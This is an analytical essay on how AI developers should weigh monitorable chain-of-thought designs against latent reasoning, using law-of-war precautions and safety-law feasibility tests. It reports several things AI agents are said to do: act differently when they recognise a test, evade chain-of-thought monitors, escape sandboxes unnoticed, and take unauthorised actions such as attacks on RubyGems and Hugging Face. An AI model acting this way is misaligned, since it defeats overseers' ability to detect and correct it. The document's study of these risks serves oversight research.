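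A developer that gives up capability for monitorability but never improves its response will gain little, though most of the loss falls on the developer itself. If the two designs attempt the same acts and do the same damage, the more monitorable one is no worse for outsiders at any value of s. A developer that overestimated its future response would therefore lose some capability without adding to the danger.

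The assumption that someone will respond to alarms becomes dangerous when the developer decides how much access to give the system. A company might give a monitorable agent access to its payment systems because it expects the monitor to catch any theft, even though nobody checks the alarms on weekends. The company should base that decision on how often its staff respond to alarms now.

False alarms also limit how far s can rise. If one task in a thousand is harmful, a monitor that catches 90% of harmful tasks and clears 80% of honest ones would, in a million tasks, catch 900 of the 1,000 harmful ones and flag 199,800 honest ones. That is about 222 false alarms for each real one. Few companies could review that many flagged tasks by hand, and an automatic safeguard that stopped all of them would make the product useless.

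### What the tests measure

A developer using the formula needs a value for q, which monitorability tests do not directly provide. On OpenAI's g-mean² metric, which counts false alarms as well as catches, the monitor in the last example scores 0.72. A monitor that caught 72% of harmful tasks and never raised a false alarm would get the same score. Reviewers could answer all 720 of its alarms, so it might well prevent more harm than the first monitor.

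Many of the tests, such as those that use hints or maths problems, don't measure harm. A model might be open about using hints but less open about stealing a password. Tests of cheating are closer to what a developer needs, but someone must decide what counts as cheating. One approach is to set a coding task that should be impossible to pass honestly and count every pass as cheating. If the model finds an honest solution that the designers overlooked, the monitor is right to clear it, but the test counts this as an error.

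Scores can also rise for the wrong reason. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) measures whether a model's reasoning reveals the factors that influenced its decision, and notes that a model could get a perfect score by listing every factor as influential. Its main finding, which is more worrying, is that monitoring sometimes failed even when the model needed its chain of thought to do the task, the situation in which researchers have had most confidence in monitoring. The experiments covered only harmless behaviour, in models much smaller than the leading ones are thought to be, so they don't show how often such failures happen with dangerous behaviour.

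*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three ways monitoring can fail: the chain of thought omits the relevant information, includes it in a form that is hard to understand, or states it clearly but the monitor still gets the answer wrong. A developer may be able to fix the third problem by using a better monitor, without changing the model. A low score caused by missing information is a much stronger reason to change the design, because no monitor can recover information that the text does not contain. The paper also found that developers may be able to train models to be more monitorable, though it is not yet clear how well the gains hold up under further training or deliberate evasion.

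Readable reasoning can mislead a monitor. In *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch*, Brodsky (2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A monitor's measured miss rate also depends heavily on the test's setup, according to Faisal's *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* (2026).

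The numbers are even harder to interpret when models recognise tests. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit in which Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal state. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that affect a substantive choice. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

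If a model behaves better when its input looks like a test, the developer will underestimate n. The comparison between designs might still be valid if this affected them all to the same degree. But a more capable design may also be better at telling tests from real use, which would make it look safer relative to a weaker design than it really is.

A large difference between two designs on the same tests, with the same monitor, is still evidence about which is easier to monitor, but it is much weaker evidence about how many harmful acts will get past the monitor.

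### Harms that need no written plan

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), reading the chain of thought works best against harms that require complex reasoning, because the model probably has to write that reasoning down. It will fail to catch harms that need no complex reasoning, which limits the importance of the chain of thought. The brief adds that very advanced models may learn to hide their intentions, and it treats this monitoring as one of several layers of defence.

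An agent breaking into a well-defended company has to find a weakness, try several approaches and keep track of what worked, but an agent can post a customer's password in a public file in one step. Its reasoning before that step may show no sign of trouble, so a monitor would have to catch the action itself.

So the value of written reasoning depends on what share of harmful acts are planned. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it raises the catch rate for planned acts from 40% to 90% and leaves the rate for simple acts at 60%. If half of all harmful acts are planned, the overall rate rises from 50% to 75%. If only a tenth are, it rises from 58% to 63%. A developer should also weight these figures by damage, which will often favour written reasoning because the worst attacks tend to take planning. Some severe harms take little planning, however, since an agent with enough access can delete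 a hospital's records with one command.

The mixture also changes as models improve. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) notes OpenAI's statement that the set of tasks GPT-6 Astra can complete without a chain of thought "is greatly expanded". A newer model may need few or no notes for a break-in that its predecessor had to plan in writing. A developer therefore can't assume that an estimate of q for last year's agent applies to this year's.

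### When a less monitorable design could be safer

Under the formula, a design that is harder to monitor can cause less harm overall if it attempts sufficiently fewer harmful acts. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of attempts under one design and 70% under another, and the developer stops everything the monitor catches. The second design lets through three times as large a share, so it is safer only if it makes fewer than a third as many attempts. The difference in catch rates matters less when the developer stops fewer of the attempts the monitor catches. If the developer stops only half of them, the second design needs to make only about 15% fewer attempts to be safer.

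Differences that large do occur. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 in the UK AISI test that went wrong in July included unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations. UK AISI found ten such runs among all 122, which leaves one in the 79 runs with the other six models. The test was unusual and one run is very little evidence, but the gap is far wider than any likely difference in catch rates.

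UK AISI's December tests bear more directly on the trade-off. Researchers told models to try to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach. According to 凤凰网科技, Mythos 5.2 refused in nearly two thirds of the runs, but when it did act, it got out unnoticed at least three times as often as earlier models. The two effects roughly cancel if we compare it with an earlier model that never refused. However, the refusals are a poor guide to what the model would attempt unprompted, because a model can refuse an instruction to escape and still be inclined to escape.

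A developer can usually make a system both more monitorable and less harmful. If some training makes a model attempt fewer harmful acts, the developer can normally give the same training to the more monitorable design. It can normally also apply the same limits on the damage a model could do. A hard-to-monitor agent with no internet access may well be safer than a readable one with full access, but a readable agent with no access should be safer than either.

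The difficult case is a technique that makes a model less likely to attempt harm but also harder to monitor. A Frontier Model Forum brief gives the example of process supervision, in which a developer trains a model on the steps of its reasoning as well as the answer. This might make the model safer while making its chain of thought less reliable for monitoring, and the brief says future research could show the trade-off to be worthwhile. A duty based on harm could permit that trade-off, which a rule that always favoured monitorability would forbid.

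But a developer that defends its design in this way needs good evidence of fewer attempts, and that evidence usually comes from a monitor. In the invented example, all three designs attempt ten acts a year. The monitor would catch four by the latent design, seven by the text design and nine by the smaller model. A company that counted only the acts its monitor caught would wrongly conclude that the latent design attempted the fewest.

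When UK AISI counted cheating in its own tests, it checked its monitor against examples that people had identified by hand, and it still described the counts as lower-bound estimates. Developers' records of real incidents also have gaps. O'Keefe and Winter mention an attack by OpenAI agents on the software service RubyGems in May 2026, which independent researchers discovered later. To compare attempts fairly, a developer needs tests that record what the agent did without relying on the monitor, for instance by logging every change to a simulated network.

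### A duty to measure before choosing

The attacker's duty to verify a target suggests how much of this a developer should have to find out. An attacker must use the best means of checking reasonably available, and keep checking while real doubt remains and a further check is practical. A developer under a similar duty would estimate n, q, s and d for each serious candidate before choosing one.

Target verification is an imperfect model because a commander needs to establish a fact, whether the building is a depot, while the developer needs four estimates that will all be rough. But the developer has less excuse, since it built the system, can run it thousands of times and has no enemy hiding the evidence. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* reports that its experiments took about 5,000 hours on specialised chips, which its researchers considered expensive. A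 company with a thousand such chips could do the same work in about five hours, although testing its largest models would take longer.

Several proposals already cover parts of such a duty. METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) suggests using measurements of monitors to decide how much and what kind of monitoring a powerful agent needs. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers regularly publish a small set of indicators. Redwood Research proposes reports on how much sequential reasoning models can do without writing it down. These reports would include internal prototypes, because researchers need to learn how architecture affects monitorability before a design is released publicly.

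These proposals mostly concern q. The first two claims that *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes testing also mostly concern q. These are that monitors cover every place where a developer uses its agents internally, and that they would detect an agent acting on its own. The proposal deliberately leaves out ways of containing an incident, such as blocking an agent's actions. A developer could pass both checks and still respond too late. Measuring s would require something like a fire drill, in which testers plant a realistic harmful act and measure how long the company takes to stop it.

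Sometimes the measurements will not settle which design is safer. The ILA study group holds that an attacker who cannot confirm that a target is military must not attack. A developer that is unsure how two designs compare does not have to abandon the project, because it can build the more monitorable one. This is a sensible default because, if both systems attempt harmful acts equally often and those acts would do equal damage, better monitoring cannot increase harm and may reduce it. A company that claims its less monitorable system is better behaved should have to produce evidence before relying on that claim.

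The duty would continue after the choice of design. Neuman's point about old intelligence also applies to estimates of q and s. An estimate of q goes out of date when the developer changes the model, and an estimate of s goes out of date when the company doubles the number of agents without adding reviewers. The risk judgement behind UK AISI's July test had gone out of date in much the same way.

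## What "feasible" would mean for an AI developer

A developer that has measured how much harm each design lets through can still reject the safest one by calling it infeasible. In the law of war, a precaution is feasible if it is practicable in the circumstances, including humanitarian and military considerations, and lawyers disagree about whether financial cost counts at all. That gives a company little guidance, because it can put a price on most of what it gives up for safety. Courts and regulators have had to decide which precautions coal mines, cotton mills and oil refineries must pay for, and they have not all reached the same answer.

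An invented case makes the answers easier to compare. A developer sells an agent that repairs software. With latent reasoning, each task costs $2 in computing and takes 20 minutes. Written reasoning works equally well but raises these figures to $3 and 30 minutes. The developer handles 100 million tasks a year at $10 each, earning $1 billion in revenue and $200 million in profit. Written reasoning would cost it another $100 million a year. Suppose everyone accepts an estimate that it would also prevent $40 million of harm to outsiders. A plain comparison of costs and benefits would favour latent reasoning.

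### "Reasonably practicable" in Britain and Australia

British safety law often requires employers to do what is "reasonably practicable". The usual definition comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner who died when part of a mine roadway collapsed. Exall's *Reasonable practicability* quotes the Court of Appeal's test. The mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", and may leave out the precaution only if the sacrifice is in "gross disproportion" to the risk. The owner has to make this calculation before any accident and, if the case goes to court, prove that it took every reasonably practicable step.

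All the developer's losses count under this test, including the ten extra minutes, but the test is weighted towards safety. The extra computing costs 2.5 times as much as the harm it would prevent. The court did not say what ratio would be grossly disproportionate, but 2.5 to 1 does not obviously qualify. If written reasoning prevented only $1 million of harm, the ratio would be 100 to 1 and the developer would have a much better excuse.

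Under Safe Work Australia's *The Meaning of 'Reasonably Practicable'*, a business first works out how likely and how serious the harm is, then looks for ways to prevent it, and considers cost last. Cost includes lost productivity, minus whatever the business would save by having fewer incidents. If death or serious injury is at least moderately likely, the regulator thinks cost will hardly ever justify leaving out a suitable precaution. WorkSafe Victoria's *How WorkSafe applies the law in relation to Reasonably Practicable* (2007) compares the cost with the reduction in risk, which is the better comparison for oversight designs because an expensive design might barely reduce a very large risk. In Australian prosecutions, unlike British ones, the prosecutor generally has to prove that the business could reasonably have done more.

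Some British duties have no such qualification. Exall gives the example of a construction rule against using timber with dangerous projecting nails or leaving it lying about. Nobody has to calculate anything, because removing a nail takes almost no effort. An absolute rule might also suit a few AI precautions, such as preventing accidental training on a model's chain of thought.

### "Feasible" in American workplaces

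American workplace law, like Article 57, uses the word "feasible", and the leading case on its meaning is the U.S. Supreme Court's *American Textile Manufacturers Institute, Inc. v. Donovan* (1981). Cotton dust causes a lung disease called byssinosis. By one estimate, at least 35,000 working and retired mill workers, or 1 in 12, had its most disabling form. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limited the dust and expected compliance to cost the industry $656.5 million. Mill owners argued that OSHA first had to show a reasonable relationship between the costs and the benefits.

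The Court disagreed. Congress had told OSHA to protect workers from toxic materials "to the extent feasible", and the Court took "feasible" to mean "capable of being done". It reasoned that Congress had already weighed costs against benefits and had put workers' health above everything except whether the protection could be achieved. OSHRC, the federal commission that hears disputes between OSHA and employers, had previously weighed costs against benefits itself. In *Sun Ship Inc* (1982), it acknowledged that the Court's reading ruled out such weighing, rather than just making it unnecessary.

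*OSHA's Feasibility Policy*, a 2016 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, explains that a limit is economically feasible if it does not threaten the existence or competitive structure of the industry, even if some marginal firms would fail. OSHA presumes that an industry can afford a limit costing less than 1% of its revenue and 10% of its profit. If the cost is higher, OSHA looks more closely, for instance at whether firms could raise their prices.

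In the invented case, written reasoning would cost 10% of revenue and half of profit, far above both figures. But if every developer had to use it, they could all raise their prices from $10 to $11 a task. As long as most customers stayed, written reasoning would be feasible, even though it costs more than the harm it prevents. This argument applies less well to an industry with a handful of leading firms, because losing one would change the competitive structure.

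OSHA must prove feasibility with substantial evidence, which it collects mainly by visiting workplaces and surveying companies. The *Harvard* note argues that this makes it hard for the agency to demand much more than an industry commonly does already. An AI regulator with the same burden of proof would find feasibility even harder to prove, since only the developer knows what its unreleased designs can do and how much they cost to run.

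OSHA also has a useful way of handling exceptions. In 1992 it limited workers' exposure to cadmium, a toxic metal, to 5 micrograms per cubic metre of air. Some industrial processes could not meet that limit with ventilation and similar controls, so OSHA set limits of 15 or 50 micrograms for the air around them and required workers there to wear respirators to keep their exposure within the general limit. An AI regulator could treat unusual products the same way. For example, an agent that talks to callers may have no time to write out its reasoning. The regulator could allow a less readable design for that use but require compensating limits, such as no access to payments, and keep the rule unchanged for agents that work in the background.

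### Why lost profit alone is not enough in a chemical plant

In 2024 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted rules that come closer to a choice between designs. They require refineries and chemical plants to consider safer technology in a fixed order of preference. Contra Costa Health's *Process Hazard Analysis/Action Items* (2011), local guidance for a county in California, gives examples of the same four categories:

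- An inherently safer design removes the hazard, for example by replacing a flammable solvent with water.
- A passive measure works without anything having to operate, like a wall around a storage tank.
- An active measure detects a problem and responds, like a switch that stops a pump when the tank is 90% full.
- A procedural measure depends on people following rules, such as getting a permit before welding.

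US federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, also require some of the riskier plants to adopt at least one passive measure or something equally protective. A company that rejects a passive or active measure must satisfy the agency that the measure is not practicable. It cannot base this claim "solely on evidence of reduced profits or increased costs".

The word "solely" leaves open how much financial damage is enough. The EPA's definition of practicability, quoted by the consultancy Primatech, includes economic factors along with technical, legal, social and environmental ones. Contra Costa County is more specific. A company there has to show that the financial effects would be severe enough to make the safer system impractical, according to the conference paper *The Definition of Feasibility as it Applies to Inherent Safety*. The same paper says New Jersey generally treats a measure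 as feasible if similar plants have used it successfully, unless something unusual about the plant in question prevents it. A rule like New Jersey's would suit AI well. If a competitor already sells a comparable agent with readable reasoning, the developer should have to explain why it cannot do the same.

In the invented case, the extra $100 million would not be an excuse by itself, because the developer would still make $100 million a year and could hardly call the service impractical. Ten more minutes also wouldn't matter much for an agent that works in the background. But before discussing how readable the agent's reasoning should be, a plant inspector would probably ask whether it needed access to the open internet at all. A monitor is an active measure, like an alarm, and the order of preference puts removing the hazard first.

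The federal duties may not last. EPA (2026) proposed to withdraw the duties to assess practicability and adopt measures, which companies would otherwise have to comply with in May 2027. The law firm Spencer Fane expected a final rule later in 2026 (*EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations*). In support of the proposal, EPA points out that about 72% of the plants under these duties had no reportable accident between 2019 and 2023, and that replacing one dangerous refinery process can cost up to $900 million. It also suggests that companies might avoid considering expensive options if doing so could oblige them to adopt one.

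That last reason applies just as well to AI. A developer that must use any safer design it finds has a motive not to look for one, so a duty to choose the safer design must come with a duty to investigate the obvious candidates. The accident record is less persuasive for AI, because five years without an accident at a refinery are better evidence of its future safety than one such year is for an agent whose model changes every few months. The EPA would also keep the duty to evaluate safer technology for new processes, and a new model is more like a new process than like an old plant.

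Still, nobody has shown that duties of this kind reduce accidents. In 2019 the EPA did not find lower accident rates in places with similar rules. It later decided that the relevant New Jersey plants had too few accidents, between zero and two a year, to support any conclusion.

### "Technically feasible" in the EU AI Act

Article 9 of the EU AI Act is the only one of these tests that legislators wrote for AI. It covers "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market under its own name, must design and develop the system to eliminate or reduce the risks it has identified "in as far as technically feasible". It must also document how it manages those risks and, if the authorities ask, show that it has complied.

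The phrase "technically feasible" does not mention cost. If the model in the invented case screened job applicants, written reasoning would be technically feasible because it works. Taken alone, the phrase would require a developer to spend any amount for any reduction in risk, which can hardly be the intention. But Article 9 covers only risks that the provider may "reasonably" reduce through design or by giving users technical information, and that word could allow the provider to consider cost. An ordinary coding agent would usually fall outside Article 9, and the Act regulates general-purpose models in a separate chapter.

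| Test | Costs that count | Who has to prove it | Written reasoning in the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Reasonably practicable" | Money, time and trouble, if grossly disproportionate | The employer in Britain; generally the prosecutor in Australia | Probably required |
| "Feasible" in US workplaces | Costs that threaten the industry | The regulator | Required if the industry could absorb the cost or pass it on |
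| "Practicable" in US chemical plants | Economic factors, but never lost profit or higher costs alone | The company | Probably required |
| "Technically feasible" in the EU AI Act | None named, though the risk must be one the provider can reasonably reduce | The provider | Required if the system is high-risk |

These laws were not written for this case, and a court might reach a different conclusion. But a 50% higher cost is not a sufficient justification on its own under any of the tests, even though the extra cost here is larger than the benefit.

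### Whether a rival's gain makes a design infeasible

Competition gives developers a stronger objection than cost. OSHA's limits applied to every cotton mill, so no mill lost customers to one that allowed more dust. A developer that voluntarily adopts written reasoning may lose customers to a competitor that does not, and if it loses enough, it may go out of business. Military lawyers accept that danger to an attacker's own soldiers can make a precaution infeasible. The developer could argue that its survival deserves similar weight.

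The comparison fails in one respect. A soldier's death is the same kind of harm as a civilian's, which is why writers such as Walzer and Luban argue about how to trade one against the other. When a company fails, its investors lose money and its staff lose their jobs, which is much less serious than death. The investors also accepted the risk in the hope of a profit. A soldier under fire cannot withdraw from the war, whereas a company can sell a different product or wait.

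A commander might also say that losing soldiers makes it harder to win, and a developer might similarly say that losing customers leaves it less able to do its job. But a customer who leaves for a rival still gets the software repaired, whereas the enemy gets the shells if a commander fails to destroy a depot. The developer's loss therefore matters to outsiders only if the rival's agent is more dangerous.

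One can work out how much more dangerous it would have to be. In the earlier invented example, latent reasoning let 6 harmful acts through each year and text reasoning let through 3. Suppose the developer switches to text reasoning and a share x of its work moves to a rival, whose design would let R acts through if it did all of that work. The total harm is then:

3 × (1 − x) + R × x

If the rival uses the same latent design, R is 6 and the total cannot exceed 6 even if every customer leaves, so switching never makes outsiders worse off. If the rival's design is twice as dangerous, R is 12 and the total rises above 6 only when more than a third of the work moves. The competition argument can therefore be correct, but it needs evidence that the rival's design is considerably worse than the developer's riskier design and that many customers would leave.

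Developers seldom have good evidence of either, and each can make the same claim. If two companies both give up readable reasoning because each believes the other is more dangerous, at least one is mistaken. Running the same tests on both companies' agents would provide better evidence than either company's opinion of the other.

A developer might reply that this leaves out the future, because a careful company at the front of the field can influence regulation and pay for safety research, and it loses that influence if it falls behind. This is plausible, but a developer that gives up monitorability to stay in front also gives up some of the safety it wanted the lead for. It would have to say what it will do with its position and when, because otherwise it could make the same argument for every later model.

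A government might also fear that a hostile state will take the lead in AI. That fear is much closer to the military case, because a whole population could suffer. But a government should make that judgement, publicly where it can, because a company that profits from the answer is badly placed to decide.

The developer should also avoid counting the same loss twice. If customers leave because the agent is slower, their lost time already counts against the design. Adding the lost sales would repeat the mistake Luban found in counting a soldier both as a person and as a military asset.

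### Designs that depend on what other developers do

Readable reasoning protects outsiders even if only one developer uses it, but other precautions need cooperation. Suppose agents from two companies negotiate a contract. One company cannot keep their messages in ordinary language if the other's agent only accepts messages in latent form, but the two companies could easily arrange it together.

Cooperation can also remove the competitive disadvantage of adopting a design that a company could use alone. Suppose two developers share a market, and each one's profit depends on what both choose, as in the following invented figures, in millions of dollars.

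| The developer's choice | Rival uses written reasoning | Rival uses latent reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 200 | 120 |
| Latent reasoning | 260 | 200 |

Each developer earns more with latent reasoning whatever its rival does, so both choose it. Competition then forces them to pass the savings on to customers, so each makes $200 million, the same as if both had kept written reasoning. Outsiders suffer more harm than they would have with written reasoning, and an agreement to keep reasoning readable would cost the developers nothing in this example.

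If rival developers privately agreed to keep the more expensive design, their customers would pay higher prices, so competition authorities would likely be suspicious. A regulation, or an open technical standard that outsiders helped write, would carry less legal risk and be harder to abandon.

Even if separate companies have only a weaker duty to coordinate, as Lazar thinks, that duty can still require easy steps. The leading developers already belong to a common body, the Frontier Model Forum. Any of them could publish a promise to keep its models' reasoning readable as long as named competitors do the same, or could support a law that binds them all. A developer that has tried neither should not be able to claim that its rivals made the safer design infeasible, because it might have helped to remove that obstacle.

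American workplace law offers a rough precedent. In 1990 OSHA proposed a limit of 2 parts per million for 1,3-butadiene, a gas used to make synthetic rubber that causes cancer in animals. In March 1996 industry and labour representatives jointly recommended 1 part per million, and OSHA adopted it. Compliance cost less than half a per cent of revenue in every affected industry. Unions had asked for 0.2 parts per million, and OSHA conceded that the risk remaining at 1 part per million was "clearly significant". Limits that AI developers write for themselves may likewise be only as strict as they find convenient.

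An agreement on AI would also have to specify what it limits. There are several candidates, each with a drawback:

- A cap on how much computation a model does between pieces of text would be simple to state, and Pachocki's figure of twice GPT-4's depth could be a starting point. But models also learn to reason without writing through better pretraining, which the cap would not prevent.
- A cap on how hard a problem a model can solve without writing, as in UK AISI's maths test, would cover every cause. It might also forbid very capable models altogether.
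- A minimum monitorability score would be closest to the purpose, but developers could train their models to do well on the test.

The easiest first step would be an agreement to publish all of these measurements, including those for internal prototypes, as Redwood Research has proposed. Developers could then see whether their rivals were moving towards latent reasoning before using that as a reason to do the same.

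Checking compliance is harder. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on AI systems in use, including chain-of-thought monitorability. Commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them, but this assumes that the company running the model cooperates. None of the twenty is adequate against a highly capable state that does not cooperate. An agreement among companies that admit inspectors therefore looks much more practical than a treaty between hostile governments, and the companies could adopt it without waiting for every state to join.

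### Safer designs that do not exist yet

A developer bound only by the attacker's duty could avoid having to use readable designs by never developing them, just as a state does not have to buy the most precise weapons.

Lubin (2025), in *Technology and the Law of Jus Ante Bellum*, explains why the law has so little effect on preparation. Most of it applies only once fighting begins. Lubin examines four exceptions that extend into peacetime, either by their wording or by interpretation:

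- States must review new weapons to check that they are lawful. Only a handful of the 174 states in the treaty publicly acknowledge doing so, and the United States, India, Iran and Israel have not joined it.
- States must protect their own civilians in advance, for example by keeping bases out of cities and building shelters.
- Armed forces owe civilians constant care, which Lubin extends to intelligence work in peacetime.
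- States must teach their soldiers the law. The treaties say explicitly that this duty applies in peacetime but give little guidance on how to meet it.

None of these requires a state to develop a less harmful weapon. In a weapons review, for instance, a state checks whether using a proposed weapon would be illegal. It does not have to compare the weapon with a safer one it could have designed.

Lubin's case for stronger duties rests on the consequences of early design mistakes. In a deliberately exaggerated example, engineers train a fleet of armed drones on data from fighting in open countryside. In a city, the drones flag people repairing rooftop aerials as threats. They raise so many alerts that the human operators cannot check them and start approving strikes on trust. By then the commander has few precautions left to take, because the engineers made the important choices years before.

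Developers similarly cannot change architecture a week before release. Contra Costa Health advises the county's chemical plants to look for safer systems from the earliest research stage, when changing the design is easiest and probably cheapest. So a duty that began only at release would come too late to affect the most important choice.

Part of the law of war already implies investment in advance. An attacker has to verify its targets, and as Lubin notes, a committee that reviewed NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia took this to require an effective system for gathering intelligence. A state has to build such a system well before an attack. Similarly, a developer that must compare oversight designs before choosing one needs to build the tests beforehand.

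Workplace safety law goes further and can cover equipment that nobody sells yet. WorkSafe Victoria treats a safety device as available if it is feasible to manufacture. American courts allow OSHA to rely on technology that someone has "conceived", if industry could refine and distribute it before the deadline. In practice, though, OSHA has relied on controls already in some use, because those are the ones it can prove will work.

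A developer's duty could depend on how close a safer design is to being usable, which Ansari's scale rates at four levels. If the technology is already in production, the developer would have to consider it for its current model. If it is about two or three years away, the developer would have to develop it for later models. If it needs perhaps five to ten years of research, the developer would owe a reasonable contribution to that research, and if it exists only on paper, the developer would owe nothing. People may disagree about which level a design belongs to, though perhaps not by much. When a second person rated seven of Ansari's twenty mechanisms, the two ratings matched on five and differed by one level on the other two. A difference of one level could still decide whether a company has to build something, so the developer should not be the only one to assign the levels.

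It is harder to say how much a developer should spend on the written alternative. One modest rule would be to match its effort on latent reasoning. A developer that spends $50 million on making latent reasoning work would have to make a comparable effort to improve written reasoning. Without such a rule, the developer would eventually compare a mature latent design with a neglected written one and correctly conclude that the written one was much worse, but the difference would reflect its past spending more than which design could have worked. The rule would not guarantee a good alternative, and a developer that made a serious attempt and failed would have met its duty.

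### Whether richer developers owe more

In war, a well-equipped air force may have to use guided bombs where a poorer one may lawfully use unguided ones. Safe Work Australia, by contrast, says a company cannot expose people to more danger because it has less money than its competitors. If the company cannot afford a precaution, it should not carry on the activity, unless the precaution's cost is clearly out of proportion to the risk.

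The Australian rule suits developers better. A developer can choose not to build a powerful agent, whereas a country under attack cannot put off fighting until it can afford better weapons. And if an agent destroys someone's files, the harm is the same whether the company behind it is large or small.

Large and small developers might still owe different precautions, because the same precaution can do more good in a larger business. Suppose a team that responds to alarms costs $20 million a year and prevents 50 cents of harm per task. For a developer with 100 million tasks a year, the team costs 20 cents a task and is clearly worth having. For a developer with one million, it costs $20 a task, 40 times the benefit, so the small company could reasonably look for something cheaper. The extra dollar of computing for written reasoning is the same for both, so a small developer that could not pay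 it would have no special excuse.

The rule could drive out small companies and concentrate the industry further. Some could stay in business by sharing a monitoring service or building on a larger company's readable model, although that would make them dependent on a competitor. The alternative, letting new companies compete by imposing more risk on other people, is a poor way to encourage competition.

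Wealth matters more for research. A developer with a very large computing budget can train two versions of a model and compare them, and if it publishes the results, other companies can use them. It is reasonable to expect more of this work from the developers that can most easily afford it.

### A proposed definition

An oversight design is feasible if a competent developer doing the same work could build and run it within a reasonable time, using methods that exist or that the developer should have developed. A design that meets this test is still infeasible if the losses, including capability, money, time and any new risks to other people, would be grossly disproportionate to the outside harm prevented. A developer that rejects the design has to show the disproportion, because it has most of the evidence.

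This is the earlier weighing rule with extra weight given to safety, and someone still has to choose how much extra. If losses counted as grossly disproportionate only above three times the harm prevented, the developer in the invented case would have to use written reasoning, because its $100 million loss is below the limit of $120 million (3 × $40 million). If customers also put the loss from slower answers at 10 cents a task, the total would rise to $110 million and the result would be the same. At a multiple of two, the limit would be $80 million and the developer could keep latent reasoning. The multiple should be higher where the possible harm is more serious, as in Australia, and a regulator should preferably set both the multiple and the rate in advance.

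Some reasons should count towards showing that a design is infeasible:

- The system could not do its job, for example because a caller would have to wait a minute for each reply.
- The system would be less capable, on a test that the developer chose before seeing the results.
- Computing, staff or delay would cost far more than the harm prevented, after subtracting what the developer would save from having fewer incidents.
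- The design would create new dangers, such as written records that expose customers' passwords.
- Nobody has yet made the design work, although the developer made a serious attempt or could not reasonably have been expected to.
- So many customers would move to a measurably more dangerous system that total harm would rise.

Others should not count, at least by themselves:

- The design would raise costs or reduce profits.
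- This particular developer cannot afford it.
- A rival would gain customers or release a better model first.
- No other company uses the design.
- The developer has already spent heavily on the riskier design, or has announced a release date that leaves no time to change it.
- Other developers will not adopt the design, when this one has never asked them to.

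## When no feasible design is safe enough

A developer that must choose the least harmful feasible design will always end up with one, even if every option is too dangerous to build. Article 57 avoids this problem for commanders because, besides governing the choice of weapons and targets, it forbids some attacks altogether and obliges soldiers to stop an attack when the facts change.

### The ceiling on civilian harm

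Under Article 57(2)(a)(iii), planners must not launch an attack if they expect incidental harm that would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Sari (2025), in *Indiscriminate attacks and the proportionality rule*, calls this an absolute ceiling. Suppose the depot stands beside a crowded hospital. The commander picks the smallest bomb that will work and the safest hour, but the planners still expect forty patients to die. The commander has taken every feasible precaution but still must not attack unless the depot is enormously important.

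The treaty does not specify how many deaths are excessive. The legal scholar Luigi Daniele has argued for a reading based partly on counting, in which civilian harm is "incidental" only if it is the lesser effect of the attack. Sari understands this to mean that an attack likely to affect at least as many civilians as military targets would be unlawful without any weighing, so even the original strike on the depot, with one target and four expected deaths, would be unlawful. Sari rejects this reading as contrary to the law and to what states do. Sari argues that harm is incidental when it is an unwanted side effect of attacking a military target, and that the amount the law allows depends on what the attack would achieve.

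An attacker may count only a "concrete and direct" military advantage, not remote hopes. Sari quotes a 2024 warning from the ICRC that some recent interpretations define military advantage ever more generously while leaving out long-term harm to civilians. A developer could do the same by counting diseases that later models might cure as a benefit of its agent, while including only the damage it expects this year. A developer that counts distant benefits should also count distant harms, such as rivals copying a design that is harder to monitor.

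The weighing rule can't supply this kind of ceiling. It compares designs that do the same job, and building nothing does not do the job. The developer needs a separate comparison between each design and having no new system at all. Let b(x) be the yearly benefit of design x over what people already use, and h(x) its expected outside harm, both in dollars. The ceiling bars x when:

h(x) > k × b(x)

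Here k is the most outside harm the rule allows for each dollar of benefit.

In a hypothetical case, a developer is choosing between three designs for an agent that would run hospitals' computer networks. Each design would bring $200 million of benefits a year. The expected outside harm is $900 million with latent reasoning, $600 million with text reasoning and $400 million with a smaller model reasoning at length. Under the duty to take precautions, the developer must choose the smaller model. But with k set at 1, all three designs exceed the ceiling, and the developer could go ahead only if k were at least 2.

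An agent that only recommends changes, which hospital staff then carry out, may still be acceptable to build. It might bring $120 million of benefits and $20 million of harm. It was not on the original list because it does a different job. Similarly, a commander who cannot bomb the depot may be able to attack its lorries later on an open road.

### Deciding not to train or release a system

Refusing to release a dangerous system is the counterpart of calling off an attack, but a system can do harm before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during an internal test. A developer therefore needs to apply the ceiling before its own staff use a model, and before training if smaller models suggest that no version of the large one would pass.

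OpenAI took some of these steps with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes an alignment evaluation that could block the model from internal use, and monitoring of all external use in which the model operates tools. OpenAI released Astra even though its monitorability had fallen. In its defence, the company reports that Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

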